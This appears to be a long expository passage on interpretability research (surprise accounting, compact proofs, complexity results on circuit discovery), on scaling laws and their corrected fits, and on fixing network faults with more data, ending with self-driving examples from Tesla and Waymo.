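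ARC has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. Each time an explanation relies on checking something that could have turned out otherwise, it adds to a total measured in bits, where one bit is the outcome of a fair coin toss. For the ten-weight network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights add 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four wedges adds 4, and the near-equality in the other two adds about 22. Any inaccuracy in the final estimate would add more, but here there is almost none. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, so ARC considers the network fully understood. The test is meant to exclude explanations that list every case, because in a deeper network such a list would contain far more bits than the weights.

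The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they "more-or-less" understand the network, though they are less sure this time.

Researchers have not fully understood even a network with 432 weights and sixteen hidden neurons, which picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They can explain some of its neurons. One holds the largest number read so far, excluding the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest exceeds that number. Others work with the maximum of the list with one number left out, which is the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time,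 but it needed 22 hidden neurons, and most of them have no known counterpart in the trained network. Only five of the trained neurons fit the pattern so far. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and small errors in describing each neuron grow as the descriptions build on one another.

Readers who took up the challenge made further progress on parts of it. One described four neurons well in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that almost every neuron matters and that the hidden activations trace a spiral over time, with the spiral's phase encoding the position. Both relied partly on observing the network's behaviour. The second reader later reduced much of the computation to linear steps, but was not sure this met ARC's conditions.

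The network with 432 weights is harder to understand than the one with 226,000, partly because of the task. The larger network performs modular addition, which has an exact, compact solution that mathematicians already knew, and weight decay removed most of what wasn't part of that solution. The standards also differ. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss by running the network after each change, whereas ARC wants to derive the accuracy from the weights. ARC acknowledges the work on modular addition as an attempt at full understanding, but doesn't think the field is close to understanding its own models in this sense.

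ARC's standard is demanding about accuracy but doesn't require that anyone can follow the reasoning, so an algorithm could meet it and leave people as puzzled as before. ARC itself doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. An engineer might usefully know that a network compares leave-one-out maxima without being able to derive its error rate. The failure to give a complete account of the network with 432 weights is therefore compatible with knowing a good deal about it.

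### Explanations that shorten a proof

A deduced estimate may still be wrong. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues sought a guarantee instead in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a project that ARC funded. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had about 8,300 weights each and were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

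The researchers first used ordinary methods to work out how the network operates. Each increase of one in a number's size multiplies the weight it gets from the attention part by about 3.4, so a number that is larger by three gets about 41 times as much. The network then copies the number with the most weight. This held for all 151 networks.

They then tried to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value. One can always do this by running all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, which requires no understanding of the network. An explanation should make the proof shorter. For example, if attention depends only on the size of a number, there is no need to check every combination. But where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, so gaps in understanding lower the accuracy it can guarantee. The table gives averages for some of the 102 kinds of proof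 they tried. Unexplained dimensions are the quantities that a proof still has to take from the network because the explanation doesn't supply them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1.1 billion |
| Separate the network's paths, check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
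| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The first step of understanding the network cut the work by a factor of about four million while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The rest of the explanation reduced the work much less and lowered the guarantee by 25 points. Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee was better in networks whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number, even when the proof was not any longer. The gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy can therefore be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together and works however the explanation was found.

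The accumulation of small errors blocked shorter proofs. The researchers could describe several of the network's matrices by one simple pattern each, plus a small remainder that looked like noise. In the network, these remainders mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied. Unless a proof establishes why they cancel, it has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but in the worst case it is 100. For the product of matrices that controls attention, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

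Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, even a correct account of a network's method would not yield a compact proof that it works. They suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens, which is close to ARC's approach in *AlgZoo*. Their transformers also used only attention, without the layers of neurons found in language models, so proofs for more realistic networks may be even harder.

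### What complexity theory proves

These failures might reflect a lack of ingenuity, but complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, offers results that don't depend on ingenuity. A problem is "NP-hard" if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

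Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this to questions about single decisions. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper and the author wants to know why. One answer is the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. Another is the smallest set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection, whatever else is true of it. For a network with no hidden layer, both are easy to find, essentially by ranking the inputs by their weights. For networks with hidden layers, finding the smallest change is NP-hard, and finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is believed to be even harder.

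This is because ReLU neurons can act as logic gates. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only if x and y are both 1. A network can therefore encode any logical puzzle, and a method that quickly answered such questions about every network would also quickly solve the puzzles.

Barceló and colleagues' results don't quite match what people find readable. Decision trees, which are lists of yes-or-no questions, are a standard example of a transparent model, yet finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-hard for them too. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is a formal stand-in for interpretability, not a definition of it.

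Explaining one decision by its inputs doesn't explain how the network works inside. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, such as a limited number of neurons that can reproduce the network's output on their own. Many versions of this search are NP-hard, generally even for shallow networks, and in many cases fast methods can't find even approximate answers. But some less ambitious searches are feasible. For example, one can quickly find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though it may also contain unnecessary neurons.

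These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, including networks built to encode a hard puzzle. Trained networks may be much easier to analyze. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work. Adolfi and colleagues defend it, arguing that nobody yet knows what makes real networks special, and point to experiments in which existing methods found unfaithful circuits. Such failures are consistent with a hard problem, but they could also come from poor methods.

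The theorems also describe how the work grows with network size, so they can't explain the trouble with *AlgZoo*. Sixteen hidden neurons form only 65,536 groups, and a computer could test all of them on sample inputs. Researchers still lack an account of what the neurons do together, and no search through subsets would supply one. People have explained the network for modular addition, even though it belongs to a broad class for which the questions the theorems cover are hard in general. The theorems do rule out a fast tool that finds the smallest circuit in any network, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

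### Circuits with guarantees

In practice, researchers look for circuits using methods that usually work but guarantee nothing. They typically switch off or replace the parts of a network outside a candidate circuit and check on some examples that the output hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan found in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that circuits that passed such tests could fail after even a tiny change to the input.

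One way to check that a circuit matches the full network is to join the two into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount for all of the infinitely many inputs within a small distance of the given examples. A similar construction can prove that the circuit keeps working when the parts outside it take any value in a given range. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard in general, but these proofs sometimes succeed, so worst-case hardness need not prevent useful results.

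Hadad and colleagues tested the method on vision models that serve as standard benchmarks in verification research, not on language models. Stronger guarantees require many more checks. Finding a circuit with at least one indispensable part takes a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, while ensuring that every part is indispensable can take a number that grows with the square of its size. For 1,000 parts, that is on the order of ten checks for the weaker guarantee and a million for the stronger one, and each check may be slow.

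A circuit with no unnecessary parts may not be the only one that produces a system's output. One toy example has six parts whose outputs are combined by "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The whole system outputs its second input, x₂. One part computes x₂ directly, so it is a complete circuit by itself. Of two other parts, one computes x₁ and the other computes the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂. Together they also give x₂, and neither can do so alone. Both circuits are faithful and have no unnecessary parts, but they describe different computations.

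*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a related problem in trained networks, where replacing the examples used to search for a circuit with others that mean the same can produce a substantially different circuit. The paper therefore seeks a guarantee that the circuit stays the same when the examples change, whereas Hadad and colleagues guarantee that a given circuit is faithful for nearby inputs. Both guarantees concern which parts belong to the circuit, so a person still has to work out what those parts compute, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

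## How much does more data improve a network, and what else does?

Engineers can improve a network they can't explain, and they can often predict how much its loss will fall. More data lowers the loss, but each further improvement takes several times as much data as the last, and other things help too.

### From a million words to a billion

Around 2000, researchers working on language software mostly trained and compared their programs on a million words of text or less. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained several kinds of program on up to a billion words. The task was to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right choices, so nobody had to label the examples by hand.

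Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount for every tenfold increase in data and was still rising at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might want to spend less on developing algorithms and more on collecting text, though they had tested only this one problem. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a 2002 reply, examined an even simpler problem, the frequency of single words. With a billion words, the estimates for many words had stabilized, but for some they still hadn't.

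In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that people working on language should stop aiming for elegant theories and rely on data instead. They even regarded memorisation as a good policy for a program with enough examples. The title alludes to an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on why simple formulas explain so much of physics.

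None of this was specifically about neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) traces the corresponding result for networks to Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, who found that the loss falls along a power law as the data, the network or the amount of computation grows. This means that each time one of these doubles, the removable part of the loss is multiplied by the same factor. If that factor is 0.8, five doublings leave about a third of that part.

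### A formula for the loss

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An average loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

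E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have. Even someone who knew every regularity of written language could not always guess the next word, because most sentences can continue in several ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, however well they are trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives:

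1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

Doubling the data to 2.8 trillion tokens would shrink the data term from 0.163 to 0.134, which lowers the total loss by about 1.5 per cent. Halving the data term would take 2^(1/0.28), or about twelve, times as much data, which is nearly 17 trillion tokens. Halving it again would take another factor of twelve. No amount of data would bring this model's loss below 1.774, because the other two terms don't depend on the amount of data.

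The formula's only inputs are the number of weights and the number of tokens. People can therefore plan a large training run without examining any activations or understanding how the finished network will work, which helps explain why the industry could grow so fast while its products remained black boxes.

### How far to trust the fit

The formula's numbers are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they extracted 240 training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading each model's size and computation from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour. The published formula fitted these points badly.

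One cause was rounding. The unrounded data exponent was 0.2849, and writing it as 0.28 raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The other was a mistake in the fitting procedure, which one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper later confirmed. The program had averaged the errors over all runs where it should have added them up, so the numbers it was minimising were so small that it stopped too early. This also explained the suspiciously narrow margins of error in the original, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit is:

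L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains a separate fit for C4, a different collection of web text. That fit is based on 54 runs and assumes that the exponents for size and data are equal. The table shows what each fit implies at 1.4 trillion tokens. The exponents can be compared across fits, but the losses aren't strictly comparable because they are for different texts.

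| Fit | Data exponent β | Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | After doubling the data | Data needed to halve the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.28 | 0.163 | 0.134 | 11.9 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 6.7 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.077 | 0.061 | 7.1 times |

The corrected exponent makes data look more effective, since about seven times as much data now halves the term. But the term is less than half as large as before, because the new fit assigns more of the loss to E, the part that nothing can remove. With unlimited data, Chinchilla's loss would fall by 0.075 according to the new fit, compared with 0.163 according to the original. Nobody can measure E directly, so any estimate of what more data could achieve depends on extending a curve far beyond the runs that produced it.

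Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the same reconstructed data with an exponent of exactly one third, for which they have theoretical reasons. With that exponent, halving the data term takes eight times as much data. The recent fits therefore agree on a factor of about seven or eight, and the factor of twelve from the published formula is probably too high.

### More data or a larger model

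With a fixed amount of computation, engineers have to trade model size against training data, because every weight takes part in processing every token. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, so a model with twice as many weights can be trained on only half as many tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in computation on a larger model. With ten times the computation, the model should be 5.5 times as large and the training set 1.8 times as large. Developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the model and the training set should grow at the same rate, each becoming about 3.2 times as large with ten times the computation.

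The difference came largely from the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in gradient descent. Engineers normally reduce it during training, and the loss is lowest if the reduction ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a long run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This made short training look worse than it was, which in turn made extra data seem less valuable relative to model size.

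Hoffmann and colleagues first tested their advice on a small scale. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the recommended size was 4.68 billion weights under the older formula and 2.86 billion under theirs. They trained one model near each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. Their large test was Chinchilla, which used about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights. The table applies the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues to both models.

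| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla loses 0.031 by being smaller than Gopher and gains 0.057 from the additional text. It also beat Gopher on a large range of tasks with a quarter of the weights and nearly five times the training text, which is the best evidence for the claim about data. The extra text may not explain all of the improvement, since Chinchilla also used a better variant of gradient descent.

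The formula also shows when to stop adding data. Suppose an engineer adds 1 per cent to the weights and, to stay within budget, removes 1 per cent of the tokens. The model term falls by α per cent of its value and the data term rises by β per cent of its value. At the best allocation these changes cancel, so:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Gopher, the two sides are 0.018 and 0.048, so the model was far too large for its data. For Chinchilla, both are 0.028. Beyond this point, adding data and shrinking the model to keep compute fixed makes the loss worse. The corrected fit removes a contradiction in the formula as originally published, which gave 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla and a best ratio of about 70, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained the model on 20 tokens per weight.

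*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically why a single ratio can serve as a rule of thumb. The best number of tokens per weight is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the amount of computation. The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the ratio stays nearly constant as C grows. But a ratio of 20 isn't best for every kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion models, which don't write strictly from left to right, need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes, with correspondingly smaller models.

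Developers also depart from the ratio on purpose, using extra data to make up for a smaller network. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training cost, but a company that serves millions of users also pays for every answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight because such models are cheap to run.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

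A lower loss is useful only if it makes a model better at something. According to the corrected formula, Gopher gives the right token an average probability of about 13.5 per cent, and Chinchilla about 13.9 per cent. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects.

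Such differences can arise because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are unrelated to any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1 to 90 per cent. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00045, which would be too small to distinguish from the errors of any fit.

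Small improvements in accuracy at each step can greatly improve a model's success rate on long tasks. If a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes it in 11 per cent of attempts. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes it in 60 per cent. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden jump even though per-step accuracy had improved smoothly.

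The formula predicts a model's average error on text like its training text, but not which abilities the model will gain or whether it will lose a particular fault like ALVINN's swerve at the bridge.

### Why does size help at all?

The fitted formula describes how the loss falls but does not explain why. One explanation starts from the superposition hypothesis. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured how the loss of Elhage and colleagues' toy model changes with the width m of its narrow layer.

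They controlled how much superposition the network used by changing its weight decay. Ordinary weight decay left rare features without directions. A reversed form, which pulls the length of every feature's direction towards 1, led the network to represent all the features in overlapping directions.

A network of width m with little superposition represents only about the m most common features, so its loss depends on how often the other features occur. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss should fall as 1/m^0.2, and halving it would take 32 times the width. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

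With strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from interference between features. Geometry sets a limit to how small it can be. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is at least:

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For the pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, the limit is 0.375, the average of the squares of its two overlaps, 0.31 and −0.81. With 50,000 features, the limit is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. When there are many more features than dimensions, the limit is close to 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. In the toy model, doubling the width also halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as they were not too uneven.

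Liu and colleagues then examined four families of published language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the last layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), and a similar calculation for the models of Hoffmann and colleagues gave an exponent of 0.88. Both exponents are close to the predicted 1.

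Matching exponents are suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce the same number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, argues that measurements of the last layer don't show what governs the loss throughout the network. A better test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the resulting change in loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how the loss depends on data. Wider models also tend to be deeper, so some of the improvement they measured may come from depth.

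*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) identifies a limit to the toy result. In networks with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them present at a time, the loss fell as 1/m only above a critical width. Narrower networks failed to represent some features at all, even though every feature was equally useful, and extra width lowered their loss only slowly. The critical width grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of features present at once. Nobody knows that number for a real language model, so it is hard to say how far above the critical width such a model is.

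If the account is right, superposition makes networks harder to interpret but improves their performance. Among toy networks of equal width, those with more superposition had lower loss. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging it so that smaller models could match larger ones. A developer who suppressed it to get neurons with clear meanings would probably have to accept a higher loss or use a wider network.

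### A theory of training without reading the parts

Simon and colleagues believe such results are the beginnings of a science they call "learning mechanics". It would describe training through a few measurable totals, much as physics describes a gas without following every particle. They expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology because it studies the parts of particular networks. In their view, the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", since experimenters can record every weight and slope.

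One of their examples concerns the step size in gradient descent. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as ½λw², where the curvature λ measures how quickly the slope changes. With step size s, each update multiplies w by 1 − sλ. If s is 0.1 and λ is 19, that factor is −0.9, so the weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero. Raising λ to 21 makes the factor −1.1, and the weight swings further from the minimum with each update. This happens whenever λ exceeds 2/s, which is 20 here.

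Real networks have millions of weights and a more complicated loss. Yet when researchers train them on all their data at once, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/s and stay there. Theorists now explain that it stays there because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. They have also proved that the curvature rises in simplified networks, but they can't yet explain the rise quantitatively in realistic ones.

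The theory has had modest practical use so far. Simon and colleagues concede that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. One useful rule is that doubling both the step size and the number of examples per step leaves the course of training nearly unchanged, so engineers can reuse settings they already found. The scaling laws guide large investments, but Simon and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent.

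Liu and Gore think they do know. They argue that data, width and depth each contribute a term to the loss, with an exponent fixed by the design of current models:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here m is the width, ℓ the number of layers, L₀ the irreducible loss, and the c's are coefficients that depend on the data and design details. The data exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model assigns more probability to the right token, the slopes of the loss shrink and learning slows. The width term comes from superposition. The depth term comes from layers that do similar jobs, whose errors partly average out.

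The formula fits several families of models, but curves with somewhat different exponents can fit the same points, so this is weaker support than it may seem. Liu and Gore present their view as a hypothesis that still needs verification. Most earlier theories derive the exponents from the data, for example from how frequency falls from common to rare features. If the data determine the exponents, a better mixture of texts could make every later increase more effective. If Liu and Gore are right, better data or a better design can lower the coefficients, but the exponents will stay the same unless the kind of model changes.

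### Levers other than data

In Liu and Gore's formula, the amount of text, D, has an exponent of one third, so halving the coefficient c_D has the same effect as using eight times as much text, and lowering it by 10 per cent has the same effect as using 37 per cent more. Seemingly small improvements in training methods can therefore replace a large data collection effort.

Correcting the learning rate schedule can improve a network without extra text or computation. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss became noticeably worse if the schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the actual training. They also lowered the loss by switching to a newer variant of gradient descent, whatever schedule they used.

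Changes to a network's design vary more in value. With the number of weights fixed, an engineer can choose a wide network with few layers or a narrow one with many. Liu and Gore estimate that the best width for the Chinchilla models is about 64 times the number of layers. But any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the removable part of the loss by less than 5 per cent compared with the best ratio. Most developers already work within that range, so they have little to gain from adjusting the ratio.

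A mixture of experts changes the design more radically, with many alternative blocks of neurons but only a few used for each token. The network can therefore have far more weights without a matching increase in computation. When Hoffmann and colleagues reviewed this work in 2022, the advantage seemed to shrink for very large models. They also discuss retrieval, in which the model looks up relevant passages in a separate collection of text. This adds data, but the model doesn't have to store all of it in its weights.

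Adding computation remains the most dependable way to improve a network, but it is expensive. If model size and data each have an exponent of one third and grow together, the removable loss falls with the sixth root of the computation. Doubling the computation lowers this loss by about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 64 times as much computation, because the model and the training set must each be eight times as large.

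The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by Bi and colleagues in which the best number of tokens per weight was lower for higher-quality text. The formula also suggests that much of an ordinary training set adds little. The corrected fit predicts that leaving out a random half of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would have raised the loss by only 0.022. Leaving out the least useful half, if it could have been identified, should have raised it by less. Careful selection therefore improves a network relative to its cost while using less data.

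Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the formula. The model produces its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training can reuse a mathematics problem with a known solution many times, and nobody has to write out the reasoning. If the model's own attempts count as "data", the claim that only data improves networks is true of almost any training, which makes it uninformative. The method depends on a reliable score, which is easier to obtain for mathematics or programming than for advice.

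Developers can also get better answers from a trained network, without changing its weights, by letting it do more computation when people use it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 30 per cent of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller, and more attempts don't help with a problem it can never solve. Liu and colleagues suspect that this kind of improvement is related to depth, since a model that writes out intermediate steps passes its results through its layers repeatedly.

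### How much text is left?

Banko and Brill wrote in 2001 that hundreds of billions of words were available online, a supply that seemed inexhaustible to researchers who used a million. Chinchilla's training set was larger than those hundreds of billions. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with a trillion weights should be trained on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion weights on 292 trillion.

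Researchers at Epoch AI, where Besiroglu and colleagues made their re-estimate, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens in 2024, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Increasing the training data from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to about 9 trillion would halve the data term, and increasing it to about 62 trillion would halve it again. A third halving would take about 410 trillion tokens, which is more than the central estimate of the stock. It would lower the loss by less than 0.01, because the data term would already be down to 0.019.

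Running out of new text may matter less if training can reuse old text. Hoffmann and colleagues did this to a small extent, going through their Wikipedia articles 3.4 times and their largest web collection 1.24 times. But most of the text appeared about once or not at all, so the number of tokens in their formula measures both how much text the model saw and how many steps it trained for. The fit doesn't show which of the two lowered the loss.

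Liu and Gore argue that the improvement came mainly from the additional training steps. They say the loss falls slowly because the gradients shrink, and that further steps would reduce it even on text the model has already seen, provided the collection is large and varied enough. If so, worries about running out of training text are exaggerated. But they infer this from a theory and from fits to training runs that mostly used fresh text, and neither shows how many times a language model can train on the same text and still improve.

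Repetition was enough for the small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. It learned to generalise by going through the same pairs thousands of times, but its task had a compact rule to discover. Language has such rules too, but it also contains many separate facts. More passes over the same text won't teach a model the date of a treaty if the text doesn't give it.

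## When a network makes a mistake, does adding examples fix it?

A network's average loss can fall while a particular fault remains. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, its developers have to change how it behaves near school buses, usually by training its network on more examples of them. This often works for scenes that resemble the new examples, but it may leave the cause of the mistake in place, and it can change other behaviour unintentionally.

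### A fault without a line of code

When a programmer corrects a faulty line of conventional code, the parts of the program that don't depend on that line work as before. Correcting a neural network is riskier because each weight affects the outputs for many different inputs.

Training a network to correct one mistake can introduce others, even in a network with only three weights. Suppose the network has no hidden units, its weights are (1, 1, 1), and its output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The output is 2 for each of the inputs A = (1, 1, 0), B = (0, 1, 1) and C = (1, 0, 1). That is correct for B and C, but the output for A should be 3. Gradient descent on A alone raises the first two weights to 1.5, which corrects the output for A but raises the outputs for B and C to 2.5.

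An engineer who notices the damage to B can start again and train on A and B together. The weights then settle at about (1.67, 1.33, 0.67), which gives 3 for A and 2 for B but 2.33 for C. Only training on all three leads to (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), which gives the correct output for each. Examples can therefore fix this network completely, but only if they include every input whose output the fix might change. A large network can more easily correct one output without changing the others, but it also has far more behaviour to preserve.

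### The repair loop

*Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, compares the training set to a program's source code and training to the step that turns source code into a working program. When a network fails in hard or rare cases, he writes, engineers respond "by including more labeled examples of those cases". He expected teams to split into many people who edit and extend the data and a few who maintain the training software. By 2019 he was senior director of AI at Tesla and was teaching the same idea, according to Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019).

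Suppose a car brakes needlessly because its network mistakes a bicycle on the rack of the car ahead for a cyclist. The engineers first obtain a recording of the mistake, perhaps one made when the driver intervened. A single picture would hardly change the network, so they search their other recordings for bicycles on racks, in different light and from different angles. People label each bicycle as part of the car that carries it. The engineers then add these pictures to the training set, retrain the network, and test it on similar pictures they kept out of training.

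The engineers also run regression tests, which check that the network still handles the cases it handled before. Here the most important tests would use pictures of real cyclists from behind. If any test fails, they look for more examples and repeat the process. Karpathy wanted software to help with this, such as by flagging pictures with a suspiciously high loss, which may have the wrong label, or pictures on which the network is uncertain.

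Nobody in this loop has to know why the network reported a cyclist. That makes the method widely applicable, but it means engineers must rely entirely on tests. A network that passes 300 tests without a failure may still fail 1 per cent of the time, since a network with that failure rate would pass all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases, engineers would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to be typical of the cases the network handles in use. Karpathy himself warned that networks can "silently fail" by adopting biases from their training data.

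### How many miles are enough?

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a human driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In January 2026 Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*, his reason was that reality has a "super long tail of complexity", meaning a great many situations that are each very rare. His earlier figure of 6 billion miles was for worldwide regulatory approval.

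In 10 billion miles of recorded driving, a situation that arises once in 100 million miles should turn up about 100 times. One that arises once in 10 billion miles should turn up once on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't turn up at all. There may be thousands of different situations that rare, so a car will keep meeting some that are missing from the recordings.

Tesla's fleet reached the 10 billion miles within months. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) cautioned that this did not mean driverless operation was about to begin. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reports that the total was 18 billion miles by late November, about 40 per cent of them in cities. Robotaxis with no safety monitor on board, which Tesla counts separately, had just passed 6 million miles, or one for every 3,000 supervised miles.

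Tesla's promised date for unsupervised driving has remained a year away. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla promised it in customers' cars for the following year. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in December Musk was "99% confident" it would work everywhere on Earth in 2027.

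Driving data may still be useful. Musk's figure was an estimate with no published derivation, and the 18 billion miles cover several years and many versions of the software. Most of those miles were probably uneventful, and the network can't learn much about rare situations from more miles like them. Total mileage is therefore a poor measure of how many faults the loop has repaired.

### A repair that regulators are checking

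In the autumn of 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, were passing school buses that had stopped with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The cars often slowed or stopped at first and then drove on. Waymo said it had finished updating the software in November to correct the fault, and in December it issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

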